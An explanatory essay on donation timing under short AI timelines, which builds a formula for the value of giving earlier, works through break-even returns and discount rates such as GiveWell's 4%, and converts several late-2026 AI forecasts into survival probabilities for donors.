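# The value of giving earlier when AI timelines are short

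## The choice between giving now and giving later

Suppose a donor has pledged $1 billion, payable in 2030, to work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, and a group of charities asks for the money in 2026 instead. *Bringing a gift forward* means spending money now that the donor would otherwise have spent on the same cause in a later year, without adding any new money. Whether that does any good depends on what happens to the world, the charities and the money between 2026 and 2030.

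The value of moving the gift from 2030 to 2026 is the difference between the good the money would do at each date. Suppose the billion would do 100 units of good in 2026 (the unit could be lives saved, or points off the chance of a catastrophe), and the same billion, plus whatever it earned in the meantime, would do 80 units in 2030. Moving the gift adds only 20 units, because the other 80 were coming anyway, and anyone who persuaded the donor to give earlier should claim credit for only those 20. If the later gift would have done 130 units, moving it loses 30. The difference is sensitive to small changes in either estimate. Raising the 2030 figure by one eighth, from 80 to 90, halves the value of moving the gift.

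### Basic concepts

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Systems that could do nearly all research and office work would probably qualify, but a better translation program would not. Some writers on giving refer instead to AGI (artificial general intelligence), superintelligence or "the singularity", but the differences between these terms seldom affect the basic argument.

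Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so an *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over possible arrival years. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* (Dickens, 2026) uses a simple timeline with a 50% chance of arrival in five years and a 50% chance in ten. The average is seven and a half years, but the timeline gives no probability to that date. A donor who plans around the average date can therefore make a serious mistake.

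The choice also depends on what the money buys. The *average value* of a field's spending is all the good it does divided by all the dollars spent, while the *marginal value* is the good that one more dollar would do. A field that spends $100 million and does 200 units of good averages 2 units per million. But its last million may have bought only half a unit, in which case a new donor's million will buy about the same.

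The gap comes from *diminishing returns*, because sensible funders take the cheapest opportunities first. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives disease eradication as an example. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because every infected person showed distinctive signs and the vaccine needed no refrigeration. The campaign cost about $1.6 billion in today's money, or at most $27 for each life it saved. Polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive.

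An *investment return* is what a donor earns by investing money before giving it. At 5% a year above inflation, $1 billion in 2026 becomes $1.22 billion in 2030. *Discounting*, by contrast, reduces the value placed on a future sum to account for the chance that the money will do less good, or none. A donor who thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the money becomes useless should value a dollar set aside for 2030 at 66 cents.

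Moral philosophers typically hold that a person's interests count the same whenever that person lives, so delay alone is no reason to discount a gift. MacAskill gives the example of planting a bomb in the woods that will kill a child, which is just as wrong if the bomb goes off in a century as if it goes off in a week. A discount can still reflect real risks to the money's usefulness, but these used to look small. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year to account for the possibility of human extinction, which reduces the value of a gift delayed by four years by less than half a percent. A short AI timeline can imply a rate a hundred times as high.

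### Three questions about amounts and dates

People who disagree about when to give are often answering different questions. One is how much society should spend on a problem in total. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this for AI risk and found that spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and over 20% of GDP in some scenarios (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If Jones is even roughly right, the world spends far too little. But the donor with $1 billion still doesn't know which year to give it, because it would fill only a small part of an enormous funding gap in either 2026 or 2030.

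A *spending schedule* sets what share of a fund to spend each year. Dickens wants to give equal amounts every year until the singularity, after which the model assumes money no longer matters. If AI arrives in five years, that means spending 20% of the fund a year; if it arrives in ten, 10% a year. If the two dates are equally likely, Dickens puts half the fund behind each plan, which means spending 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If AI then arrives at the five-year mark, a quarter of the fund will be unspent. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a far more elaborate model and arrives at about 12% a year over the decade in an intermediate scenario, compared with the roughly 3% a year that the effective altruism community was then spending.

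The value of moving a sum from one year to another is the difference it makes to the results of existing plans. A funder who has found the best possible schedule gains nothing by moving one more dollar in either direction, because any gain would mean that a better schedule existed. So if bringing money forward looks very valuable, current plans are probably too slow. The value of moving each additional dollar also falls as more money is moved, so a good case for moving the first $100 million does not by itself justify moving the whole billion.

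### Small donors and large funders

Someone with $10,000 can ignore that last complication, because so small a gift barely changes the field's total funding. The donor needs only to compare the marginal value of money at each date, but that still requires a forecast of what other donors will spend. If donors with the same aims will have much more to spend in 2030, they will have used up the cheaper opportunities by then, and the $10,000 goes further now. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that because the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, individuals and small grantmakers should give before it does, to neglected projects that the biggest funders will pass over. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) sets out a case for holding most philanthropic money back until AI systems are driving very fast progress in AI itself, but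 in it MacAskill and fellow researcher Tom Davidson regard the case as much weaker for small donors.

A donor who gave $1 billion in 2026 would roughly match what Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, is likely to give that year to all causes other than global health. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and about half of that goes to global health charities.

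A gift of that size has no single marginal value. Its first million goes to the best project still short of money and its last million to a considerably worse one, so the donor has to add up the returns as they fall. Taking the money out of 2030 also makes every remaining dollar of that year's funding more valuable, which increases the loss from moving the money.

Large donors, unlike small ones, also have to consider how grantees and other donors will react to their giving. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, discussed this in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, a post about the foundation it advised. He explained that Open Philanthropy did not want a reputation for closing the whole funding gap of every strong charity it found, because other donors would then have a reason to avoid the causes it favoured. It also preferred to cut its support for a cause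 slowly, so that grantees could plan.

### The older arguments for patience and urgency

Donors debated when to give long before they considered AI timelines. The standard case for giving later is that investments grow and donors learn. Over thirty years, a 5% real return multiplies a gift by 4.3. MacAskill suspects that growth is the least important consideration and gets the most attention because it is the easiest to quantify. Learning can be worth far more. By MacAskill's figures, saving a life costs about $7 million at the margin through US government spending and about $3,500 through bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation. A donor who learns about bednets and switches from American programmes could therefore save about two thousand times as many lives with the same money. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) criticises the most extreme version of this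 reasoning, the economist Philip Trammell's idea that a fund might invest for a century or more before giving.

Waiting can do more good than giving now, even while opportunities are getting worse. In an example that MacAskill calls "watch then pounce", the best charity available today does 1 unit of good per dollar, and that figure falls by 20% each year. Each year there is also a 10% chance that a new opportunity appears that does 2 units per dollar. A donor who waits seven years has a 52% chance of seeing one, which is worth 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 units per dollar in expectation, slightly more than giving now.

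One reason to give now, according to *Giving now vs. later* (Wise, 2013), is that people may grow less altruistic with age and never give at all. A donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities, prevents donors from spending the money on themselves, but they can still change their minds about which charities deserve it. *Slow Philanthropy* (SSIR, 2026) observes a related problem among very rich donors, whose giving lags far behind their stated ambitions. Wise also notes that some harms accumulate until somebody ends them. Eradicating smallpox in 1967 instead of 1977 would have spared ten years of victims. The cheapest ways to help also tend to disappear as the world gets richer.

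The high returns that very poor households can earn on cash gifts are a weaker reason to give now than they seem. These returns can be 30% a year or more, well above any stock index, which is the basis for a popular argument that charity "compounds" faster than investments do. MacAskill replies that the recipients, not the donor, hold the proceeds, and they are unlikely to put them into whatever does the most good next. The benefits spread out until they grow only about as fast as the world economy. They make a gift more valuable whether the donor gives this year or in ten years.

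A patient donor can also give money away now. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* points out that some gifts are investments, since they leave more resources available for later work. For example, a grant to train researchers or recruit other donors spends money now so that more people and money are available in 2030.

### How short timelines reopened the question

AI first entered this debate as a reason to wait. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Karnofsky had so far seen few good ways to spend money on the risks, but billions of dollars' worth might appear later. This was one of four ways in which saved money might do five times as much good as the best global health charities of the day. As a rough illustration, Karnofsky gave each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is then 34%, so a saved dollar would do on average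 1.7 times as much good (0.34 × 5) as a dollar given to those charities. Open Philanthropy kept its annual budget at 5% of available capital.

That reasoning depends on a long gap between saving and spending. A 5% return multiplies a gift by 4.3 over thirty years, but by only 1.22 over four. Short timelines also weaken the case for "watch then pounce". Suppose transformative AI is as likely to arrive in any given year as the new opportunity, and money is useless once it does. The opportunity then has an even chance of coming first. If it is twice as good as giving today, a donor willing to wait forever expects 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is no better than giving now.

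In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?* (2025), a biologist who had pledged part of their income to charity saw two reasons to give to global health immediately. If superintelligence came soon and went badly, they would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went well, nobody would need their help much.

The weak point is the assumption that money stops mattering when transformative AI arrives, which MacAskill and Davidson reject. They expect some of the most cost-effective giving opportunities to appear during the period of very fast progress, and they think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn ten to a hundred times their original investment by investing first. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) answers that other donors' AI shares will have grown just as fast. It reports MacAskill's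 draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and gives Manifund's own figure as 30–50%. Both sides accept that transformative AI may be near, so a short timeline alone does not determine when to give.

The question became practical in 2025 and 2026, when holders of AI company shares made very large pledges. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Those pledges were worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's November IPO, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, when they too will be able to choose when to give.

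## How to calculate what a shift in time is worth

In the opening example, a gift would do 100 units of good in 2026 and 80 in 2030, so waiting would keep 80% of its value. Donors almost never know this percentage directly, but they can calculate it from estimates of how much the money will grow, how likely it is to still be useful, and how much good each dollar will do at the later date.

### Building the formula

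Suppose a donor could give one dollar either now or in year T. If we count the good it would do now as 1, all other values in the calculation are in units of the good a dollar does today.

A dollar invested at an annual return of r becomes (1 + r)^T dollars after T years. This multiple is the *growth factor*, G. At 5% over four years, G is 1.22.

Transformative AI may arrive before the donor gives. Let S be the chance that it has not arrived by year T, and let w be the value of a dollar spent after it arrives, relative to one spent just before. On average, money given in year T keeps a fraction q of its usefulness, called the *timelines factor*, where q = S + (1 − S)w. If S is 0.5 and w is 0.2, then q is 0.6. If money becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives, w is zero and q equals S.

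The last input is the *effectiveness ratio*, k, which is the good an extra dollar would do in year T, if transformative AI has not arrived by then, divided by the good an extra dollar would do now. It falls below 1 when good opportunities disappear or other donors take them, and rises above 1 when donors learn to choose better.

By year T the donor has G dollars, each useful to the degree q and each doing k times as much good as a dollar does now. Waiting is therefore worth G·q·k. Giving now is worth 1, so bringing the dollar forward gains

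**1 − G·q·k**

A negative answer means that the donor should wait.

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) made a similar calculation for an imaginary donor, Mary, who has $1 million and might wait ten years to give it. It multiplied her financial return by the change in cost-effectiveness and by "persistence", a factor for the risk that the fund loses the money or drifts from its purpose. On average, waiting was nine times as good as giving now, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40. At that average, bringing Mary's gift forward would lose eight dollars' worth of good for every dollar moved. None of the three factors accounted for the arrival of transformative AI. A donor who worries about both AI and persistence can include a factor for each.

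### A worked case and the break-even return

Suppose the wait is four years, q is 0.6 and k is 0.5. These values and the returns in the table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Annual return | G after four years | Value of waiting (G·q·k) | Gain from giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.31 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 2.07 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 35% | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 6.55 | 1.97 | −0.97 |

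At 7%, bringing $100 million forward does as much good as finding $61 million of new money today. At 60%, the same move reduces the total good done by about as much as the $100 million achieves when it arrives.

The *break-even return* is the return at which the two dates are equally good. To find it, set the value of waiting equal to 1:

(1 + r)^T · q · k = 1

(1 + r)^T = 1/(qk)

r = (1/(qk))^(1/T) − 1

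Here qk is 0.3, so the money has to grow to 3.33 times its original amount in four years, which takes a return of about 35% a year. To make up for the same 70% loss of value, the donor would need 83% a year over a two-year wait, but only 13% a year over a ten-year wait.

The break-even return is useful because it reduces the decision to whether investments will return more than that figure. Estimates in the discussion under *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* ranged from an assumed 5% a year after inflation to a suggested 50–100% from specialist AI funds. Someone who accepts the illustrative q and k would do better to give now at the first figure and wait at the second. The tenfold return that Forethought considers plausible would also make waiting better if it came within the four years, since 10 × 0.3 = 3.

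The AI researcher Paul Christiano states a similar rule in yearly rates in an essay with the same title as Wise's, *Giving now vs. later*. He would give now only if the advantage of a well-chosen gift over an ordinary use of money is shrinking faster than the market return minus economic growth. He subtracts growth because the benefits of a gift eventually grow with the world economy, and a gift made four years sooner gets four more years of that growth. This extra growth belongs in the formula's k, which has to compare all the good done by each dollar, not just the first year's.

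### Rewards that grow and discounts that fall

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies the same calculation to decisions about when to retire, when an animal should start to breed, when to extract oil and when a learning algorithm should explore. In each case, the value of waiting is a reward, which usually grows with time, multiplied by a discount, which falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows at a faster rate than the discount falls, and the time to stop is when the two rates are equal.

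For a donor, the reward is G·k, the number of dollars times what each can do, and the discount is q. (Tannira and Bettencourt use G for the discount, so their symbols differ from these.) If the losses in the worked case are spread evenly over the four years, k falls by 16% a year and q by 12%. A 7% return doesn't offset the fall in k, so the reward shrinks by 10% a year before any discount for AI. With a 60% return, the reward grows by about 35% a year, more than the 14% needed to make up for the discount.

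Thinking in rates also helps donors avoid comparing too few dates. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows by the same amount every year, with a discount of 5% a year. Someone who can collect it only in year 5 or year 60 should take it in year 5. But the best time is year 20, when its discounted value is nearly twice as high as in year 5. Similarly, a donor who finds that giving in 2026 is better than giving in 2036 has not shown that it is better than giving in 2028. Founders Pledge notes that a ratio below 1 in its own ten-year estimate would not have ruled out waiting for some other period.

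### Counting the whole gift

The easiest mistake is to claim credit for the whole gift, which in the worked case at 7% means claiming a gain of 1 when the true gain is 0.61. *If More Now, Less Later*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the correction that giving more now means giving less later. According to the post, though, a donor has good reason to give now if worthy recipients are quickly running out, which corresponds to a low k in the formula.

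In the mid-2000s, for example, several European governments backed a plan to pledge money for vaccines over many years and borrow against the pledges, so that health services could spend the money sooner. Barder and Yeh (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Front-loading and Predictability of Immunization*, modelled the effect of spending the same resources over ten years instead of fifteen. One advantage of spending faster is that vaccinating two people this year, rather than one this year and one next, protects everyone around them for longer. But borrowing costs money, and a faster programme has to reach remote families sooner, at a higher price per child.

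After borrowing costs, the faster programme gained 214 million years of healthy life, and the slower one gained 194 million. Speed therefore added 20 million years, about 10% of what the slower programme would have achieved anyway. Crediting the borrowing scheme with all 214 million would overstate its value more than tenfold. The model is rough, and Barder and Yeh trust the comparison between programmes, which is what matters for timing, more than either total.

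### Leaving out growth

Another mistake is to compare a dollar now with a dollar later, when the donor who waits will have more than a dollar. MacAskill correctly compares giving today with giving a larger amount later. Comparing equal sums sets G to 1, which in the worked case gives a gain of 0.7 whatever the return. At a 7% return, this modestly overstates the correct gain of 0.61, but at 60% the correct result is a loss of 0.97.

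People who know finance well have made a less obvious version of this mistake. Jansen and Katz, two McKinsey consultants, argued in *For Nonprofits, Time is Money* (2002) that foundations should pay out faster. They imagined a foundation with $1,000 that earns 10% a year, spends 1% on administration and gives away 5%. Over fifty years, its grants add up to $6,355. Jansen and Katz discounted each grant at the same 10% that the portfolio was earning, and concluded that the grants were worth only $830 today, less than the foundation started with.

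The law professor Michael Klausner criticized this reasoning in *When Time Isn't Money*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Growing the money at 10% and then discounting it at 10% leaves its present value unchanged. The missing $170 is the present value of the foundation's administrative costs, not a loss from delay. A company discounts a project at the return it could have earned elsewhere, because money in the project can't also be in the market. That reason doesn't apply to a foundation that waits, because its money stays in the market the whole time.

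Jansen and Katz also tried a 15% rate, their estimate of the return society could earn on grants made today. Klausner points out that at this rate, a grant made 48 years into the foundation's life that feeds someone three meals a day for a year counts for as much as a meal and a half now. A return on grants is at least the right kind of rate to use, since the benefits of early grants can build up. But Jansen and Katz took the 15% from seven organisations that ran job-training businesses, and few grants keep up that return for half a century.

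Equal sums are sometimes the right comparison. Suppose a billionaire has promised to give $1 billion, whether in 2026 or 2030, and will keep whatever the money earns in between. Charities get none of that growth, so for them G is 1, or a little less after inflation, because at 3% a year $1 billion in 2030 buys what $888 million buys in 2026. With q and k as before, bringing this pledge forward gains about 0.73 per dollar, even if the billionaire's shares are rising by 60% a year.

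Whether it is a good idea to ask for the money early can therefore depend on the terms of the pledge. The Anthropic co-founders promised 80% of their wealth rather than a fixed sum, so most of the growth on their unsold stock would eventually go to charity, and G has to include it. The same applies to a billionaire who would later give the extra earnings to similar causes, whatever the terms of the pledge. If a charity borrows against a pledge, as in the vaccine scheme, the interest rate replaces the investment return. At 5% a year, a dollar spent in 2026 uses up $1.22 of the 2030 money.

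### Counting one risk twice

The definition of k includes the condition "if transformative AI has not arrived", which is easy to forget. A donor might set q at 0.6 because AI may arrive within four years, and then lower k from 0.5 to 0.3 because safety research will be no use once AI has arrived. This counts the same risk twice. At a 7% return the mistake only raises the gain from 0.61 to 0.76, but it also raises the break-even return from 35% to 54%. A donor who expected to earn 45% a year would then give now, even though waiting was worth 1.33 times as much.

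You can't tell from the final answer that this has happened. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in the reward has exactly the same effect on the decision as a higher discount rate. So 0.6 × 0.3 could also have come from a donor who expects AI later but thinks opportunities are disappearing quickly.

One way to decide whether a risk belongs in q or k is to imagine reaching 2030 without transformative AI. The risk belongs in q if it has gone away by then, and in k if it remains. For example, if governments write their main AI laws in 2028, a grant made in 2030 to inform those laws will be too late even if AI progress has stalled, so that loss belongs in k. The chance that an AI takeover in 2029 makes all laws irrelevant belongs in q.

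Inflation causes similar confusion. A donor who uses an after-inflation return in G has already allowed for ordinary price rises, and shouldn't lower k just because salaries will be higher in 2030. If the salaries of AI safety researchers rise faster than other prices, k should reflect only the excess.

### Why the formula fails for large gifts

The formula gives the value of moving one more dollar. A small donor can multiply it by the size of the gift, but a large donor can't, because each dollar moved raises k a little.

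Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first dollar moved gains 0.6 and that the gain falls by 0.1 for every $100 million moved. Multiplying 0.6 by a billion dollars gives a total gain of $600 million. The true total is $100 million, because the first $600 million moved gains $180 million worth of good and the last $400 million loses $80 million. The donor would have done better to stop at $600 million. Founders Pledge warns that its advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million.

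Tannira and Bettencourt distinguish one-off decisions from decisions about how to divide a stock over time. If a reward can't be split, or if twice the money always does twice the good, the donor should spend everything at the best moment. If returns diminish, the donor should spread the money over time. On the best schedule, moving another dollar gains nothing, so G·q·k equals 1 for every later year.

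The best giving schedule can depend heavily on how the good done increases with spending. The examples here leave k aside and assume that the chance of money becoming useless stays at 12% a year. If good rises in proportion to spending, a donor who earns 7% should give everything away at once, and one who earns 60% should keep waiting indefinitely. If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, Tannira and Bettencourt's solution is to spend 12% of the remaining fund every year, at either return. The grants then shrink by about 6% a year with a 7% return and grow by about 41% a year with a 60% return.

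### When the factors move together

Nobody knows G, q or k exactly, and multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer even when all three averages are right.

If q stays at 0.6, the average k stays at 0.5, and returns of 7% and 60% are equally likely, the average of G is 3.93 and waiting is worth 1.18. Waiting therefore seems better than giving now, even though the average return of 33.5% is slightly below break-even. This happens because money compounds, so the high return raises the average of G by more than the low return lowers it.

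That answer is also wrong if high returns come with a low k, as they may well do. If Manifund is right about other donors' AI shares, a boom that multiplies one donor's fund will also crowd the field with other donors' money. Suppose k is 0.1 after a boom and 0.9 otherwise, so that it still averages 0.5. Waiting is then worth 6.55 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.39 after a boom and 1.31 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.71 without one. Giving now is better in both cases, even though using the averages favored waiting.

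G and q can also be linked. AI shares might rise most in the futures where transformative AI arrives early, and if money is worth little afterwards, the donor's gains would come too late to do much good.

Other links favour waiting. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* notes that if AI arrives later, people have more time to build up resources and work out a good strategy. Money may then be most plentiful in the futures where each dollar does the most good, in which case averaging the amount of money and the good per dollar separately would understate the value of waiting.

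Founders Pledge found the correlations among its own factors too weak to change its conclusion, but Mary's money was in an ordinary index fund. A donor whose wealth is in AI companies has much more reason to worry about correlations, because the event that makes that wealth grow also determines how many other donors there are and how long the money stays useful. It is safer to calculate the value of waiting separately for several possible futures, each with its own arrival date, return and k, and then average the results, weighted by how likely each future is.

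## How AI timelines discount later giving

The worked case set the timelines factor, q, at 0.6. To find their own figure, donors need a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and a view of what money can do afterwards. They also need to separate AI from the other reasons for valuing future money less, because published discount rates usually combine several of them.

### Why a later gift might be worth less

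*Pure time preference* means discounting a benefit only because it comes later, and moral philosophers typically reject it. Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 developed a standard model of how to spend a fund over time, called it "ethically indefensible", as Dickens notes in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020).

A later gift may also do less good because the people it helps may be richer by then. An extra $100 matters less to a family living on $2,000 a year than to one living on $1,000. Incomes in most poor countries would rise even without transformative AI, so this loss belongs in the effectiveness ratio, k.

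The remaining reason to discount later giving is the risk that money will become useless, or that the donor will lose it or stop using it well. Dickens estimated each of these risks separately, then added a rate for changes in the giving opportunities themselves.

| Reason to discount | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Superintelligent AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
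| Economic collapse | no estimate |
| A government seizes the assets | 0% to 0.05% |
| An institution drifts from its values | 0.5% |
| An individual donor drifts | 10% |
| Giving opportunities get better or worse | −10% to 10% |

The evidence behind the rows varies a lot. The figure for seizure comes from a record of 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, in which only Russia and China had a nationwide expropriation. The 0.5% for institutions comes from what Trammell describes as a cursory look at foundations that were intended to last. The 10% for individuals comes from small surveys of effective altruists, which suggest that around half drop out within five years. The last row can be negative because donors learn, and in a young field next year's best idea may be much better than this year's.

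Without that last row, Dickens put the total for an institution at 0.5% to 2.3% a year. The upper figure looks too low, since the top ends of the essay's rows add up to 3.75%. It seems to use 1.78% for AI, the highest rate implied by surveys of AI researchers, instead of the table's 3%, which comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2020, Metaculus users gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2043. Dickens's best guess for donors to global poverty was 0.5% to 1%. For more neglected causes it was below zero, which implies that donors should wait to give.

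The AI row counts only the cases in which money stops being useful, either because of extinction or because abundance makes it unnecessary. Dickens thought it likely that a superintelligent AI could keep using saved money to do good. That possibility needs its own term, w. The older estimate includes it in the rate, so a donor who copies the rate can't tell how much of it comes from the date AI arrives and how much from the assumption about whether money stays useful.

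### GiveWell's 4%

GiveWell recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries, and many of its estimates depend on benefits that come long after a grant. For example, a child who avoids malaria or worms may earn more as an adult. GiveWell discounts those later earnings by 4% per year.

In an internal document, GiveWell (2020) built this 4% discount rate from 1.7 percentage points for rising consumption, 1.4 for "temporal uncertainty" and 0.9 for side benefits such as better nutrition and less stress, which can build on one another if they start sooner. It included nothing for pure time preference. James Snowden, who led the work, recommended the rate. A colleague who gave an independent view preferred 6% but found 4% reasonable.

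GiveWell measures gains as percentages of what people consume, and a fixed sum of money becomes a smaller percentage as incomes grow. A 4% discount rate on percentage gains is therefore equivalent to a higher rate on gains in dollars, which Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) put at more than 7% in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*.

The part of the discount rate relevant to AI is the 1.4 points for temporal uncertainty, the yearly chance that some event or long-term change prevents the benefits. GiveWell's examples include catastrophe, political instability and major changes in economic structure, which transformative AI would certainly bring. But if AI accounted for the entire 1.4%, it would take 49 years to have an even chance of arriving. A donor who sees an even chance of it arriving within seven years needs 9.4 points for AI alone, which raises the total rate from 4% to 12%. A dollar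 earned twenty years after the grant then counts for 10 cents instead of 46.

GiveWell seems to have kept its 4% rate. In 2023 it commissioned a review from the research group Rethink Priorities, which recommended 4.3% because it expected faster growth in consumption. The review kept the 1.4 points, with low confidence, after finding that other organisations close to effective altruism used rates from 0.1% to 2.3% for existential risk. In January 2026, *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) still treated 4% as the current rate and also recommended 4.3%.

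How much the objection matters depends on the charity. GiveWell told a donor that it counts both deaths averted and future earnings for its top charities, and that its 4% discount rate applies to the earnings. A higher rate therefore lowers the estimated value of deworming most, because that value comes mainly from what children earn later. Joshi, reviewing the rate for the charity analysts SoGive, calculated that raising it from 4% to 4.8% would make deworming look about 15% less cost-effective.

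Adding the full 9.4 points may also be too much. AI could transform rich economies years before it does much for incomes in rural Malawi, and a child saved by a bednet today might live to benefit from whatever comes later. GiveWell's critics are right that 1.4 points is too little to account for a short timeline, but the correct addition is smaller than the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives.

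### Turning a timeline into a survival probability

The survival probability, S, is easiest to calculate when the chance of arrival is the same every year. If m is the number of years until AI has an even chance of having arrived (the median), then

**S = 0.5^(T/m)**

With a seven-year median, the chance of arrival is 9.4% a year, and S, the chance of no arrival within four years, is 0.5^(4/7), or 0.67. S is 0.40 with a three-year median and 0.83 with a fifteen-year median.

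Few people believe that the chance of AI arriving is constant, though the assumption is convenient. Someone might think that AI almost certainly won't arrive next year, that the early 2030s are the most likely time, and that if it hasn't arrived by 2040, there must be a serious obstacle. Dickens uses two distributions that come closer to this view. In a *log-normal* distribution, the timeline is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it, and very long waits are rare. A *Pareto* distribution has a fatter tail, so long waits are more likely, and it needs a minimum, before which arrival is impossible.

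The table compares three timelines that share a seven-year median. The log-normal one gives a 68% chance that AI arrives in three and a half to fourteen years, and the Pareto one has a minimum of three years.

| Timeline | S after 2 years | After 4 years | After 14 years | After 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Log-normal | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
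| Pareto | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The shape of the timeline matters a good deal for a four-year wait. If money is worthless after AI arrives and giving opportunities stay equally good, the break-even return is 10.4% a year with the constant chance of arrival and only 6.1% with either of the other timelines. A donor who expects 8% would give now under the constant chance and wait under the others, even though all three have the same median. An even more peaked timeline, such as the one with equal chances of arrival in exactly five or exactly ten years, can remove the discount entirely, because S after four years is still 1.

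The donor also has to recalculate S as time passes. With a constant chance, a year without transformative AI doesn't change the forecast, so the median is still seven years away and the chance of getting through the next four years without it is still 0.67. With the log-normal timeline, the annual chance of transformative AI starts relatively low and then rises, so a donor who reaches year 4 without it has only a 0.54 chance of reaching year 8 without it. The Pareto timeline gives a similar 0.57 at that point, but afterwards, the longer transformative AI has taken to arrive, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be. By year 16, the chance of four more years without it is 0.83.

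A donor who decides in 2026 to wait until 2030 shouldn't assume that the same reasoning will justify waiting until 2034. In 2030, they would need to redo the calculation with that year's probabilities.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters disagree about when AI will arrive and what counts as its arrival. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several of their forecasts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so nobody can convert the prediction into S or check it afterwards. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work while costing no more than five times as much as a human. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median forecast for that was 2050.

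The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on earlier events inside AI companies. One is the "Automated Coder", which exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Another is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which exists when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

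The table converts four forecasts into S after four years, assuming a constant yearly chance from the date of each forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Even chance by | S after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050 | 0.89 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | 2033 | 0.67 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | 0.31 |
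| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2027 | 0.09 or less |

The Metaculus figure comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which also reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The two figures roughly fit a constant 9% chance each year.

The last two rows show how far a forecast can move in three months. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their forecasts because METR, an organisation that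 measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. That estimate is very uncertain, as METR would not be surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, so a donor's S should allow for the chance that somebody does.

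Recent forecasting errors give some reason to put less weight on the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions and sit on the LEAP panel alongside other experts, had underestimated AI the most. AI company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The panel's members have recently erred toward underestimating progress, though this doesn't prove that the panel is wrong about 2050.

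A low S for automated researchers doesn't necessarily mean a low S for transformative AI, because a company could replace its research staff while most farms, hospitals and parliaments carry on as before. Donors therefore have to decide which event changes the value of their money. The automation of AI research may be the deadline for a grant to develop safety methods that human researchers will test by hand. The deadline for bednets is when poor countries stop needing charity to pay for them, which could be much later. One donor may reasonably use an S below 0.1 for the safety grant and 0.8 for the bednets.

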